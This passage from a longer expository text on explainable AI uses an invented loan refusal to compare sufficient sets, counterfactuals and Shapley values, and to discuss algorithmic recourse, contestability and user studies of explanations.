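A simple way to find a minimal sufficient set is to let each fact vary in turn and check whether approval becomes possible. For the applicant, the lender first fixes the missed payment and the debts, lets the job vary, and uses the solver to search for a file that gets an approval. There is none, so the job can be left out. If the missed payment may vary as well, the solver finds a file with 15 points, so the missed payment has to stay. Letting the debts vary instead produces a file with 20 points, so they have to stay too. These three searches prove that the two facts together guarantee a refusal and that neither does so alone. With more facts, the order in which they are tested can affect which sufficient set the lender finds, and it may not be the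 shortest.

The proof covers every possible file, but the lender needs the model itself to produce it, whereas anchors require only the ability to run the model. For each query, the solver must search for a counterfactual that changes only the released facts, which is hard for neural networks and combinations of trees. Unless somebody adds constraints, the proof also covers files that could never exist, so the reason may include facts that make no difference for real applicants.

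Sufficient sets can also explain approvals, unlike the search that removes evidence. The neighbour got his loan because his debts are low. That fact alone guarantees approval at a threshold of 40, since the other two conditions add up to only 30 points.

### How each kind of explanation determines the other

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the complete list of minimal sufficient sets determines the complete list of counterfactuals, and vice versa. Each counterfactual is a minimal "hitting set" of the sufficient sets, which means it contains at least one fact from each of them and no unnecessary facts. Each minimal sufficient set is likewise a minimal hitting set of the counterfactuals.

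A sufficient set of facts guarantees the refusal as long as none of those facts changes, so a counterfactual has to change at least one fact in every sufficient set. Conversely, if a set contains none of the facts in some counterfactual, those facts can change and reverse the decision while the set stays the same, so the set is not sufficient.

The applicant's file shows the relationship at five thresholds:

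| Threshold | Minimal sufficient sets | Counterfactuals | Importance for the refusal (M, D, J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | {M, D, J} | {M}, {D}, {J} | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 40 | {M, D} | {M}, {D} | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 20 | {M}, {D, J} | {M, D}, {M, J} | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 |
| 15 | {M}, {D} | {M, D} | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 10 | {M}, {D}, {J} | {M, D, J} | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

A fact is necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, so changing it alone would reverse the decision. The missed payment is necessary but not sufficient at 40, and sufficient but not necessary at 15. The importance scores don't distinguish between these two cases, or between 65 and 10.

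Checking the minimal sufficient sets against the counterfactuals can catch mistakes, including one in the paper that proved the theorem. The paper's example is a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read a post in an online discussion. The person skips long posts, and also short posts by unknown authors in old threads. For a short post by a known author in a new thread, Ignatiev and colleagues give "short" and "new thread" as the only minimal sufficient set. But "short" and "known author" are also sufficient, because the person reads short posts by known authors in any thread. The post would be skipped if it were long, or if both the thread were old and the author unknown. Picking one of the facts changed by each of these counterfactuals gives both sufficient sets. The mistake doesn't affect the proof, but it shows how easily a reader who follows one path through a tree can miss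 another reason for the same result.

The theorem applies only if a counterfactual may give the changed facts any possible value. A search that replaces each income with the average tries only one of many possible incomes, so it may miss some counterfactuals. The lists of counterfactuals and minimal sufficient sets can also differ greatly in length. If a file has ten counterfactuals of two facts each and they share no facts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sufficient sets.

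Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can find it in practice, and that collecting counterfactuals first is often faster than searching directly for the smallest sufficient set.

### The logical case against Shapley values

Some of the same researchers have used sufficient sets to criticize SHAP. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. By the theorem, no counterfactual includes an irrelevant input either. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) showed in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that Shapley values can nevertheless rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones.

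One of the functions in their follow-up paper could describe a lender's software that sends a reminder if an application arrived online and exactly one of its three documents is missing. An applicant applies online with all three documents and gets no reminder. The three documents are the only minimal sufficient set, and the online application is irrelevant, because she wouldn't have got a reminder if she had applied at a branch either. If the baseline treats every combination of inputs as equally likely, each document has a Shapley value of −0.12 and the online application has +0.17, the largest in absolute terms.

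The follow-up paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), proves that functions with this defect exist for any number of inputs from four upwards. Other functions give a relevant input a value of zero. The proof doesn't establish how common such functions are. For the mildest defect, an irrelevant input with a value other than zero, it guarantees a minimum of about 250 of the 65,536 possible functions of four yes-or-no inputs, or 0.4%. With five inputs, the guaranteed share falls to about 0.0015%. Huang and Marques-Silva describe their bounds as loose, so the true shares may be much higher. Even the true shares wouldn't show how often the defect occurs in lending, because the functions that lenders use are not a random sample. Huang and Marques-Silva also disclose that the NeurIPS conference rejected the paper. In earlier experiments, Ignatiev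 and colleagues (2020), who include Marques-Silva, had found a strong correlation between counterfactuals and SHAP's explanations.

A Shapley value measures how far each fact moves the output away from the baseline. Applying online makes a reminder more likely across all the combinations in the baseline, so +0.17 is correct by that standard. The critics argue that an irrelevant input should still get zero, because earlier advocates of the method promised that value for a feature with "no influence on the prediction". The promise holds if "influence" covers every file the model might process, but not if it covers only what determined this applicant's result. People who read an explanation of their own case will usually assume the second meaning, so the criticism is a fair warning about how they will interpret the numbers, though it is less convincing as a refutation of the mathematics.

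The critics don't want to abandon Shapley values. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, propose a new definition of SHAP scores that they say avoids the flaws. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists other responses, including one that borrows power indices from the study of voting. But Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still call the use of Shapley values a prime example of a lack of rigour.

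Linking the scores to sufficient sets solves the problem of irrelevant inputs. Suppose a set of facts has a value of 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't, and the Shapley formula divides that 1 among the facts. In the reminder example, each document then gets 0.33 and the online application gets 0. But the facts in the applicant's loan refusal still get 0.5, 0.5 and 0 at both 40 and 15. One number per fact can't show whether two facts were enough only together or whether each would have been enough alone.

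### Choosing between a weight, a sufficient set and a counterfactual

When two explanations of one decision point to different facts, the first thing to check is whether they explain the same output, against the same baseline or replacement values. If they do, running the model with the disputed fact changed, alone and together with the other facts, will show whether one of them is wrong. If neither is, they answer different questions, and the choice depends on what the reader wants to know:

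- **How far did each fact move the number?** Give weights, and state the output and the baseline. A caseworker comparing points needs these, but they don't show what would have happened without a given fact.
- **What made the decision certain?** Give a sufficient set. It suits an auditor who wants to know which other applicants the lender must also have refused, or anyone asking about an approval. If it is an anchor, state its precision and how the software generated the files.
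- **What would have led to a different decision?** Give a counterfactual.

A single sufficient set or counterfactual can mislead if there are others. At a threshold of 15, a letter that mentions only the missed payment would be true, but an applicant who proved that the payment record was wrong would then be refused again because of her debts. A better letter would say, "Your missed payment and your heavy debts were each enough for a refusal." At a threshold of 40, the letter should give the combination of the two as the reason.

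## Using a counterfactual as advice or as grounds for a challenge

At a threshold of 40, the applicant would have got the loan if her file had shown no missed payment, or if her debts had been lower. Both counterfactuals help her understand the refusal, but only the second is useful as advice, because she can lower her debts before applying again but can't undo a missed payment. If the missed payment on her file belongs to somebody else, however, the first counterfactual, unlike the second, gives her good grounds for challenging the refusal.

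In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested that a single counterfactual could help someone understand a decision, contest it and get a different one in future. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue in *Explanation Hacking* (2024) for keeping these purposes separate. In their example, a bank rejects a 65-year-old's loan application, mainly because of age. The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger, or had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. The counterfactual about age explains the decision and may support a complaint, but nobody can act on it. The one about debt and income gives the applicant practical advice but omits the main reason for the rejection.

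Researchers call the means of getting a different decision later "recourse". In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Alice Huang and Thomas Grote point out that people who seek recourse assume the decision was sound and the advice honest. Someone who contests a decision suspects an error, which the lender may prefer to hide.

### Four assumptions behind the advice

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, found that counterfactuals are useful to the people who receive them only under four assumptions, which developers easily overlook:

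1. A change in an input corresponds to something a person can do.
2. Developers can compare changes in different inputs by looking only at how the values vary in the training data.
3. The explanation can ignore decisions that others make about the same person.
4. The model stays the same over time, has only two possible outcomes, and is monotonic, so that moving further in a helpful direction never hurts.

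The distance measures used to search for counterfactuals rely on the second assumption, but how much incomes vary among applicants doesn't show how easily this applicant could raise hers. The third assumption fails if, for example, she empties her savings to pay off a loan and a landlord then turns her down for having no savings. The lender may also choose among more than two outcomes, including approval at an interest rate she can't afford.

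The first assumption fails more often than it seems to. A person told to increase his income can ask for a raise, work more hours or look for another job, and each affects his file differently. Suppose he could get credit with either $5,000 more income or six more months in his job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he may as well just stay in his job for six months. If he needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job, the advice about income looks right, but moving resets his length of employment to zero, so he may be refused again. Waiting for an annual raise increases both his income and his time in the job, so a raise smaller than $5,000 could be enough.

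### Actions that change several inputs

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, turn this problem into a calculation. In their example, a lender approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ 225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only 200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in her position save 30% of their salary. One can then work out what a raise would do:

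1. Find the part of her balance that her salary doesn't account for. Here 30% of $75,000 is $22,500, which leaves $2,500.
2. Set her salary to the new figure, such as $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Her balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000. A raise of $10,000 is enough, and the counterfactual asked for $25,000.

Side effects can also make advice fail. If a model of crop yields recommends moving a rice paddy uphill, the farmers may find that the move also lowers the temperature, by about 1°C per 100 metres, and that the predicted yield stays the same. Karimi and colleagues prove that copying a counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if the inputs a person changes have no effect on other inputs. They propose searching for actions instead:

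minimise cost(A) subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

where h is the decision, x is the person's present file, and x_A is the file that would result from the actions A, including their side effects.

This is a better definition of good advice, but it requires knowing how the inputs affect one another. An applicant who spends her whole raise of $10,000 reaches only 210,000 and is refused again. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) treats the true causal relationships as unknown and takes a probabilistic approach. A lender that can't estimate such effects could at least avoid promising that a raise of a certain size will be enough.

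People can also change an input without changing what it is supposed to measure. The applicant's brother could take over one of her loans on paper while she keeps making the payments through him. Her recorded payments would fall to 800, but she would be no less likely to default. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) criticises existing methods for ignoring this, since they look for changes that improve the prediction, whether or not the person's true qualifications improve as well.

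### When the rule changes before she reapplies

Suppose the applicant missed the payment four months ago and started her job nine months ago. The lender tells her, truthfully, that it would have approved her with debt payments of 800 instead of 920. She pays off a small loan, reapplies a month later and scores 30, which would have been low enough under the old rule. But the lender has since lowered its limit and now refuses anyone with 30 points or more, so it refuses her again even though she followed the advice in its letter.

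Other plans would have turned out differently:

| What she does | When she reapplies | Score | Limit of 40 | Limit of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts her payments to 800 | In a month | 30 | Approve | Refuse |
| Moves to a job that pays 2,300 | In a month | 30 | Approve | Refuse |
| Cuts her payments to 800 and keeps her job | In four months | 20 | Approve | Approve |
| Changes nothing | In four months | 60 | Refuse | Refuse |
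| Changes nothing and misses no more payments | In nine months | 15 | Approve | Approve |

The last plan only requires her to wait, and it works under either limit because the missed payment drops out of the 12-month window. A search that treats past payments as unchangeable would never find this plan.

Lenders update their models for many reasons, including changes in the population, improvements in how developers build the model, and routine maintenance (*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, 2026). The usual remedy is robust recourse, which means recommending changes that should still work after an update. This tends to require more of the applicant, such as waiting another three months. The same paper reports that aiming for robustness causes harms of its own and that promising it worsens disparities between groups. It would be fairer for the lender to bear some of the risk, for example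 by honouring its old rule for six months for anyone who follows its advice.

The advice can itself cause the update. If many applicants lower their recorded payments without becoming safer borrowers, a model retrained on their loans will give low payments less weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) therefore sets a stricter standard. Anyone whose changes would get them accepted by the original model must also be accepted by the updated one, whatever mix of old and new data the lender uses for retraining.

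When places are limited, people can follow good advice and still lose out to other applicants. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) illustrates this with four candidates for two places. The two who are rejected improve their scores and reapply, but a stronger newcomer also applies, and one of the two is rejected again. No change to an individual's file can guarantee success, and a letter that gives only the score needed last time should include that warning.

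### Explanation Cards

Even if the rule stays the same, applicants may read more into a counterfactual than it supports. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. She decides to earn an extra $5,000 a year, save it, and reapply at 34. Three natural readings of such advice can be wrong:

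- Going further is safe, so a balance above $14,000 or a higher income would also lead to an approval.
- Other changes along the way, such as being two years older, make no difference.
- People with similar files would succeed by making the same change.

All three readings held for a decision tree that the researchers trained on Californian survey data to predict who has a high income. They failed for a random forest, a model that combines many trees, trained on the same data. In that model, a person who worked more hours than the counterfactual specified could lose the favourable prediction.

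Günther and colleagues also prove that if the second and third readings both fail, even for tiny changes, the counterfactual gives no information about how the model treats other files. Their proof allows the model to be any continuous function, which can match the counterfactual and still take any values at a limited number of other points. This is a very wide range of possible models, so somebody who knows that the lender uses a points table can infer much more from the same counterfactual.

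Their solution is an Explanation Card, on which the provider of the explanation has to work out and state which readings are valid. For a counterfactual, the card gives:

- the decision and the change that would reverse it
- the range of values within which the change still works
- which other changes make no difference and which might undo the result
- which similar applicants would get the same decision and advice.

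According to one card, based on German credit data, an applicant should open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. The advice still holds if the applicant saves more, as long as they don't open a checking account, but a change of job could affect the result. According to another card, someone with a bachelor's degree would be predicted to have a high income if they got a master's and worked 32 hours a week. This holds only if their education doesn't go beyond a master's, so a doctorate could undo the benefit, which few people would suspect without the card.

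For a decision tree, developers can read these ranges off the path that leads to the approval. The invented lender's table is just as easy, and a card for the applicant could read:

"We would have approved you if your debt payments had been 40% of your income or less, however long you had been in your job and even with the missed payment on your record. The same applies to anyone with a recent missed payment and debt payments above 40% of their income."

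In the terms of the previous section, this card gives a sufficient set for an approval. Günther and colleagues make the same connection and say that counterfactuals should come with anchors that describe where they are valid. But a card describes one version of the rule, and the statement about her job would be false if the limit were 30.

They also designed a SHAP card for doctors. In one example, the SHAP values for age rose with age among similar patients, but increasing one patient's age alone lowered the predicted risk, because the SHAP values for other inputs also changed. The card shows how much the prediction itself can change with age, so a doctor can see whether the SHAP chart is a reliable guide.

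The evidence for the cards consists of theorems and worked examples. User studies are left to future work, so it is unknown how often people make these mistakes or whether the cards would prevent them.

### Whether recourse should come first

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, make the main moral argument for recourse:

1. A good life includes making long-term plans and carrying them out.
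2. People can't do this if algorithms and bureaucracies cause setbacks that they can neither foresee nor reverse.
3. Recourse lets people reverse such decisions across a wide range of circumstances.
4. Recourse therefore supports something essential to a good life, and institutions have reason to provide it.

The third premise is the weakest. The applicant planned her finances around the advice and paid off a loan, but the advice stopped working within a month and she was refused again at 30 points.

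Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that recourse has value but reject the view that it is ethically preferable to other explanations. They point out that a decision can have thousands of true counterfactuals, so somebody has to select a few. Selecting the ones people can act on may exclude the main reason for the decision, as with the 65-year-old. It also suggests that the applicant is the one who has to change. They compare this to a landlord whose building burned because its materials violated fire regulations. The landlord tells the tenants that the fire wouldn't have spread if they had lined the walls with fountains instead of books. This is true, and the tenants could act on it next time, but it hides the landlord's responsibility.

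They add that recourse tends to ignore people's circumstances and values. A teacher who learns that the bank would have approved an engineer may have no realistic way of becoming one. Advice to cut non-essential spending may count church donations as non-essential. A company can also keep looking until it finds an explanation that suits it, as it can with importance scores. They call this explanation hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a publishable result. They propose that developers register their selection method in advance and stick to it.

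They conclude that explanations should aim first at understanding, and they answer three objections. The first is that any true counterfactual provides some understanding, to which they reply that a peripheral one provides very little. The second is that several counterfactuals can be true, but they reply that some can still matter more than others. The third is that people want advice, and they reply that the lender can give it alongside the main reasons, as long as it calls the advice a recommendation. Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien had already argued in *From Explanation to Recommendation* that recourse is a recommendation problem.

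The last reply is persuasive, and the dispute is smaller than it first appears because a letter can include both. The second is harder to apply because the applicant's missed payment and debts were each necessary at a threshold of 40, and nothing in the rule makes either "the" reason. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they offer no method for finding the core reasons and that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool for identifying them.

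Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects that recourse gives power to the institution as well as to the individual. A counterfactual lets a person achieve more, but it doesn't give her enough information to judge whether the decision was reasonable. If she badly needs a different outcome, she has little choice but to comply, so whoever selects the counterfactual can influence how she lives. Pamuk gives the example of a child-protection agency that uses software to tell parents they must move house or get mental health treatment to keep their child.

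One reply is that human officials already make such demands. Pamuk answers that people can question an official in person, and that an algorithm's requirements are less likely to make sense to them. Pamuk adds that everyone who complies makes the algorithm look more accurate, which makes it harder to reform. The argument is strongest when the state makes the decision, because a borrower turned down by one lender can often try another.

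According to Barocas and colleagues, giving people more choice also creates problems. To tailor its advice, a lender must learn more about the applicant's life, which intrudes on her privacy. If it offers many counterfactuals instead, it may reveal the model.

### Counterfactuals as evidence against a decision

*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) uses counterfactuals mainly to assess the past decision and treats advice as inessential. It starts from the principle that only things plausibly under a person's control can justify unequal treatment. A lender should therefore show that changes within the applicant's control would have led to an approval, and that changes to irrelevant attributes, such as her race, would not have.

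This gives her something to check, but both kinds of evidence are incomplete. She may have missed a payment because she was in hospital, which she could hardly control. A test that changes only her race would miss proxies for it, such as her address.

Huang and Grote examine more systematically how far counterfactuals help people contest decisions. By their definition, a person can contest a decision if she has information that gives her grounds to demand that the institution revoke it. The information must show a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review, but it need not prove the error. They then consider three kinds of faulty decision.

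The right counterfactual can help someone challenge a discriminatory decision. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. To build a case, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also needed evidence that his disorder had affected the result and was irrelevant to the work. An employer could have told him, just as truthfully, that he would have got the job with a PhD, but that would not have helped his case. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to use any counterfactual that reveals an improper reason, even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision. But the number of counterfactuals to check grows quickly with the number of attributes, because a model might reject someone who would have succeeded only if they were both white and male. With ten yes-or-no attributes,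 there are 1,023 possible combinations of changes.

A generally accurate model can also be wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" would help him challenge the prediction if he knows enough medicine to see why it matters.

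Counterfactuals are least useful for finding errors in the data. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio, the customer will notice only if the counterfactual happens to mention that ratio. It is much simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. A letter that advised the loan applicant only to lower her debts would give her no reason to suspect that someone else's missed payment was on her file.

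Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual chosen by the institution is a poor basis for a challenge. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) likewise finds counterfactuals, LIME and anchors of limited value for challenging decisions. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test several changes of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the field. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a legal right to similar testing, which would let people submit altered inputs, see whether the decision changes and use the results in an appeal, without hiring a lawyer or seeing the inside of the model.

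One objection is that enough queries would reveal the model anyway. Eight queries would reveal every decision in the invented lender's table. Queries can also expose other people's data, and well-off applicants may be better at using them to game the system. Huang and Grote acknowledge these problems and propose limiting the number of queries, although a limit also makes it more likely that someone misses the evidence she needs. A reasonable compromise would be to let people test the facts they dispute and any protected attribute, while an independent body runs wider searches.

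### Checks before giving advice

Running a counterfactual confirms that it is true. Before a lender sends it as advice, it should also:

1. Show the applicant the facts on file and correct any errors. If the missed payment isn't hers, she needs a new decision, not advice.
2. Name an action she can take. If only time can change a fact, give the date when it will stop counting.
3. Run the file as it would look when she reapplies, including side effects and the passage of time.
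4. Test larger changes and other likely changes, and state the range within which the approval holds.
5. Test the advice against any planned rule and a somewhat stricter threshold. If it fails, warn her or promise to honour the present rule until a certain date.
6. Consider whether the action would make her a safer borrower or only improve her file, and whether it could harm her elsewhere.
7. List the main reasons for the refusal separately, including those she can't change.

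If she applied in October and the missed payment was in June, the letter could say: "We refused your application because you missed a payment in June and your debt payments exceed 40% of your income. If the missed payment isn't yours, tell us and we will decide again. Otherwise, you can reduce your debt payments to 800 a month and reapply by April under our present rules. You can also wait until July, when the missed payment will no longer count, but our rules may have changed by then."

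## What people learn from each kind of explanation

An applicant can misunderstand a refusal letter even if every statement in it is true. If the letter cites a missed payment and high debts, for example, she might think that either one was enough for a refusal, and see little point in disputing the missed payment unless she also lowers her debts. Experiments with readers can show how common such mistakes are.

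These experiments measure four outcomes, and success on one doesn't guarantee success on another. Readers may get better at predicting what the system will do in other cases. They may make better decisions with the system's help, as a caseworker should. They may judge the decision fairer or feel satisfied with the explanation.

### Predicting what the system will do

In an early comparison published in 2009, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with different explanations, then tested how well the participants understood the system. Explanations of why the system had behaved as it did led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it had not done something else led to poorer understanding than the "why" explanations, although people still performed adequately. This is a little surprising if most people who ask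 "why" have an alternative in mind.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, isolated the effect of explanations more carefully. They tested how well 32 students, all with some training in computer science or statistics, could predict the outputs of two neural networks. One network rated film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned over $50,000. The students studied 16 cases with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted again. In another test, they predicted how the network would respond to an altered case, before and after seeing an explanation of its original output. The networks were wrong on half of the cases, so students couldn't succeed by giving the answer they thought was true.

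LIME's importance scores raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from about 71%. Anchors and a step-by-step path to a counterfactual each raised it by 5 points, but with so few students those gains could be chance. No method clearly helped with the film reviews. For altered cases, comparing the case with a typical example the network had learned helped most, raising accuracy by 9.5 points from about 63%. Even the two positive results are weak evidence, because Hase and Bansal report 20 such changes in accuracy, and at the usual 5% significance level about one of them would look like a real effect even if none of the methods worked.

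One failure shows why a sufficient set can be a poor basis for prediction. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary". The anchor applies only to reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it couldn't help students predict that the rating would change to negative.

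In 2023, Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne compared counterfactual with causal explanations in four experiments with 731 people. A causal explanation has the form "because you asked for a high amount, your application was not approved". Participants found the counterfactuals more helpful, but counterfactuals did not help them predict the AI's decisions more accurately than causal explanations did.

A counterfactual might teach people more if it gave a range of values instead of a single one. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues tested this in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026) with 236 people who estimated the prices of Dutch houses with an AI's help. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group got no explanations and another got SHAP scores. The third got "point" counterfactuals, such as that the AI's estimate would have been €50,000 lower if the house had 95 square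 metres of living space. The last group got "interval" counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature, such as 90 to 100 square metres.

After seeing the AI's estimates for 20 houses, participants predicted its estimates for another 20. None of the three explanation groups did significantly better than the group without explanations. This is discouraging for Explanation Cards, which also give ranges that are meant to help readers understand more of the model. However, the AI was a random forest with ten inputs, and a card for a three-line points table has much less to explain.

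### Deciding with the system's help

In the first 20 rounds, participants saw the AI's estimate and had to estimate the true price. The interval group came significantly closer than the group without explanations. The point group also did better than the group without explanations, but the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.079), and the three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from each other. These results don't quite support Röber and colleagues' claim that interval explanations were clearly superior. They are good evidence that intervals helped, but not that they helped more than ordinary counterfactuals.

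In both this experiment and Celar and Byrne's, people made better decisions without getting better at predicting the AI. Celar and Byrne found that counterfactuals improved participants' own decisions more than causal explanations did. An explanation can apparently help people use one output sensibly without helping them predict the next one.

The largest body of evidence suggests that explanations usually have a small benefit. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between set options, such as approving or refusing. People given an AI's advice and an explanation did better than people with no help (4,589 participants), but explanations added little to the advice alone (7,706 participants). Experiments with a higher risk of bias tended to report bigger gains, so the true benefit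 may be even smaller.

Haag also compared importance scores, counterfactuals and similar cases, and found that the kind of explanation made no significant difference. This doesn't show whether a sufficient set works better than a counterfactual, because Haag put anchors and counterfactuals in the same category. The analysis also covers people who use a system to make decisions, such as caseworkers, not the people those decisions affect.

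Knowing how certain the system is may help a caseworker as much as an explanation does. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations of individual outputs didn't significantly improve people's performance compared with showing only the AI's confidence. In Cau and Spano's study of loan approval and job candidate screening, the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of accuracy and over-reliance in both tasks. The lender could apply this cheaply by showing its staff the score next to the threshold, so that they look more closely at an applicant with 41 points than at one with 70.

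### Judging the decision fair

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods report a much larger experiment on fairness. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three invented decisions by public authorities, about a refugee who wanted to move nearer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student who had applied for a master's programme. Each participant saw one style of reason for all three decisions, and learned either that an official had decided or that the process was fully automated. Participants then rated the fairness of the outcome and the process from 1 to 7.

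The table shows how much each style raised the average rating, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Automated decision | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| The authority followed "the applicable regulations" | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| The general criteria | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| The criteria and a counterfactual about this case | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| The criteria and the cause in this case | 1.22 | 0.82 |

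Reasons about the individual case had the largest effect, especially for automated decisions. Participants generally considered human decisions fairer, by more than 0.47 points when the letter gave no individual reason and by about 0.2 when it gave one.

Causal and counterfactual reasons did equally well overall, but the causal one did better in the daycare case. The causal reason was that the centres the mother had chosen were full. The counterfactual was that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away. Perhaps this sounded as if her choice was the problem, which is what Sullivan and Kasirzadeh dislike about explanations that focus on what the applicant could change.

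All these reasons were written for the experiment, and no real system made the decisions. The ratings therefore show which letters sound fair. An authority could presumably improve the ratings just as much by giving a false individual reason.

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared four kinds of explanation for decisions such as loan refusals and car insurance prices. The first listed the influence of each input, the second gave the change in each input that would have altered the result, the third described a similar past customer, and the fourth gave statistics for people of the same age, gender or occupation. In an online experiment, 325 people each saw only one kind, or none, and the kind of explanation rarely affected how just they thought the decision was. Another 65 people saw all four kinds for the same applicant, as if four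 lenders had refused him. They rated the explanations differently, and gave the one describing a similar past customer the lowest ratings.

Interviews with 19 people help explain the low rating. One participant objected that a past employee's poor performance didn't mean the next one would perform badly. The same participant approved of a loan refusal because the applicant learned what would have led to approval, such as £2,000 more income. Importance scores gave people something different to dispute. Another participant agreed that existing debts were relevant but thought "minus 7" for them was out of proportion.

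Most refused borrowers receive only one letter, so the experiment with 325 people is the better guide to how they will react. Together with the German results, it suggests that giving people a reason specific to their case matters more than the form of the explanation. A lender that asks a focus group to choose between four versions of a letter will probably overestimate how much the choice matters.

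### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Readers seem to like a counterfactual mainly when it sounds like good advice. *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI* (Domnich, 2025) analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 196 people, who rated their overall satisfaction and seven qualities of each counterfactual. The seven qualities together accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Satisfaction was most strongly associated with how realistic the suggested changes seemed and how much the reader believed they would work. On scales from 1 to 6, an extra point for either quality was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness. Fairness had no clear effect.

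Realism may have mattered partly because of the study's design. Domnich included absurd suggestions, such as increasing an income from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and real letters would vary less in realism. People who rated a counterfactual highly on one quality also tended to rate it highly on the others, so they may have been reporting a general impression. But if the pattern holds, the loan applicant would prefer "reduce your debt payments to 800" to "we would have approved you without the missed payment". She can't act on the second explanation, although it is the one that could reveal an error in her file.

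The participants only gave ratings, and nobody tested what they had understood. Hase and Bansal collected ratings and tested understanding, and found no sign that the explanations students rated highly helped them more. When a student rated an explanation 5 out of 7 instead of 4, the chance of a correct prediction could have been anywhere from 3 percentage points lower to 5 points higher. Explanations that combined four methods were among the highest rated, but raised accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points. Comparisons with a typical example helped most with altered cases, but got the lowest ratings for the income data.

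Asking people whether they understand an explanation is not a reliable way to find out whether they do. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model increased both people's sense of understanding and their trust in the AI, and that trust rose most among those who felt they understood more. Both measures are self-reports, so a fluent but false explanation might also increase them. Self-reports don't always favour counterfactuals. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, people reported understanding counterfactuals less well than explanations based on the applicant's features.

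Preference and understanding probably diverge because they involve different tasks. A reader can like an explanation just because it makes sense of the case in front of her, but to predict another decision she has to work out which parts still apply when the facts change. For example, "You would have been approved with debt payments of 800" is easy to follow, but she can't tell from it whether 840 would have been low enough.

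### Why an explanation can increase trust in a wrong decision

Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of a system that advised people on managing diabetes. Some participants saw the rule behind the advice, while others saw examples of similar situations. Seeing the rule slightly improved participants' understanding of the system. But both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation.

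This can happen even when the explanation is entirely faithful. If the missed payment on the applicant's record is somebody else's, a caseworker who reads "missed payment and heavy debts" will still find the refusal sensible, because those are good reasons to refuse a loan. Without the explanation, the caseworker might have opened the file and noticed the wrong name. The applicant can notice the error more easily because she knows she paid on time.

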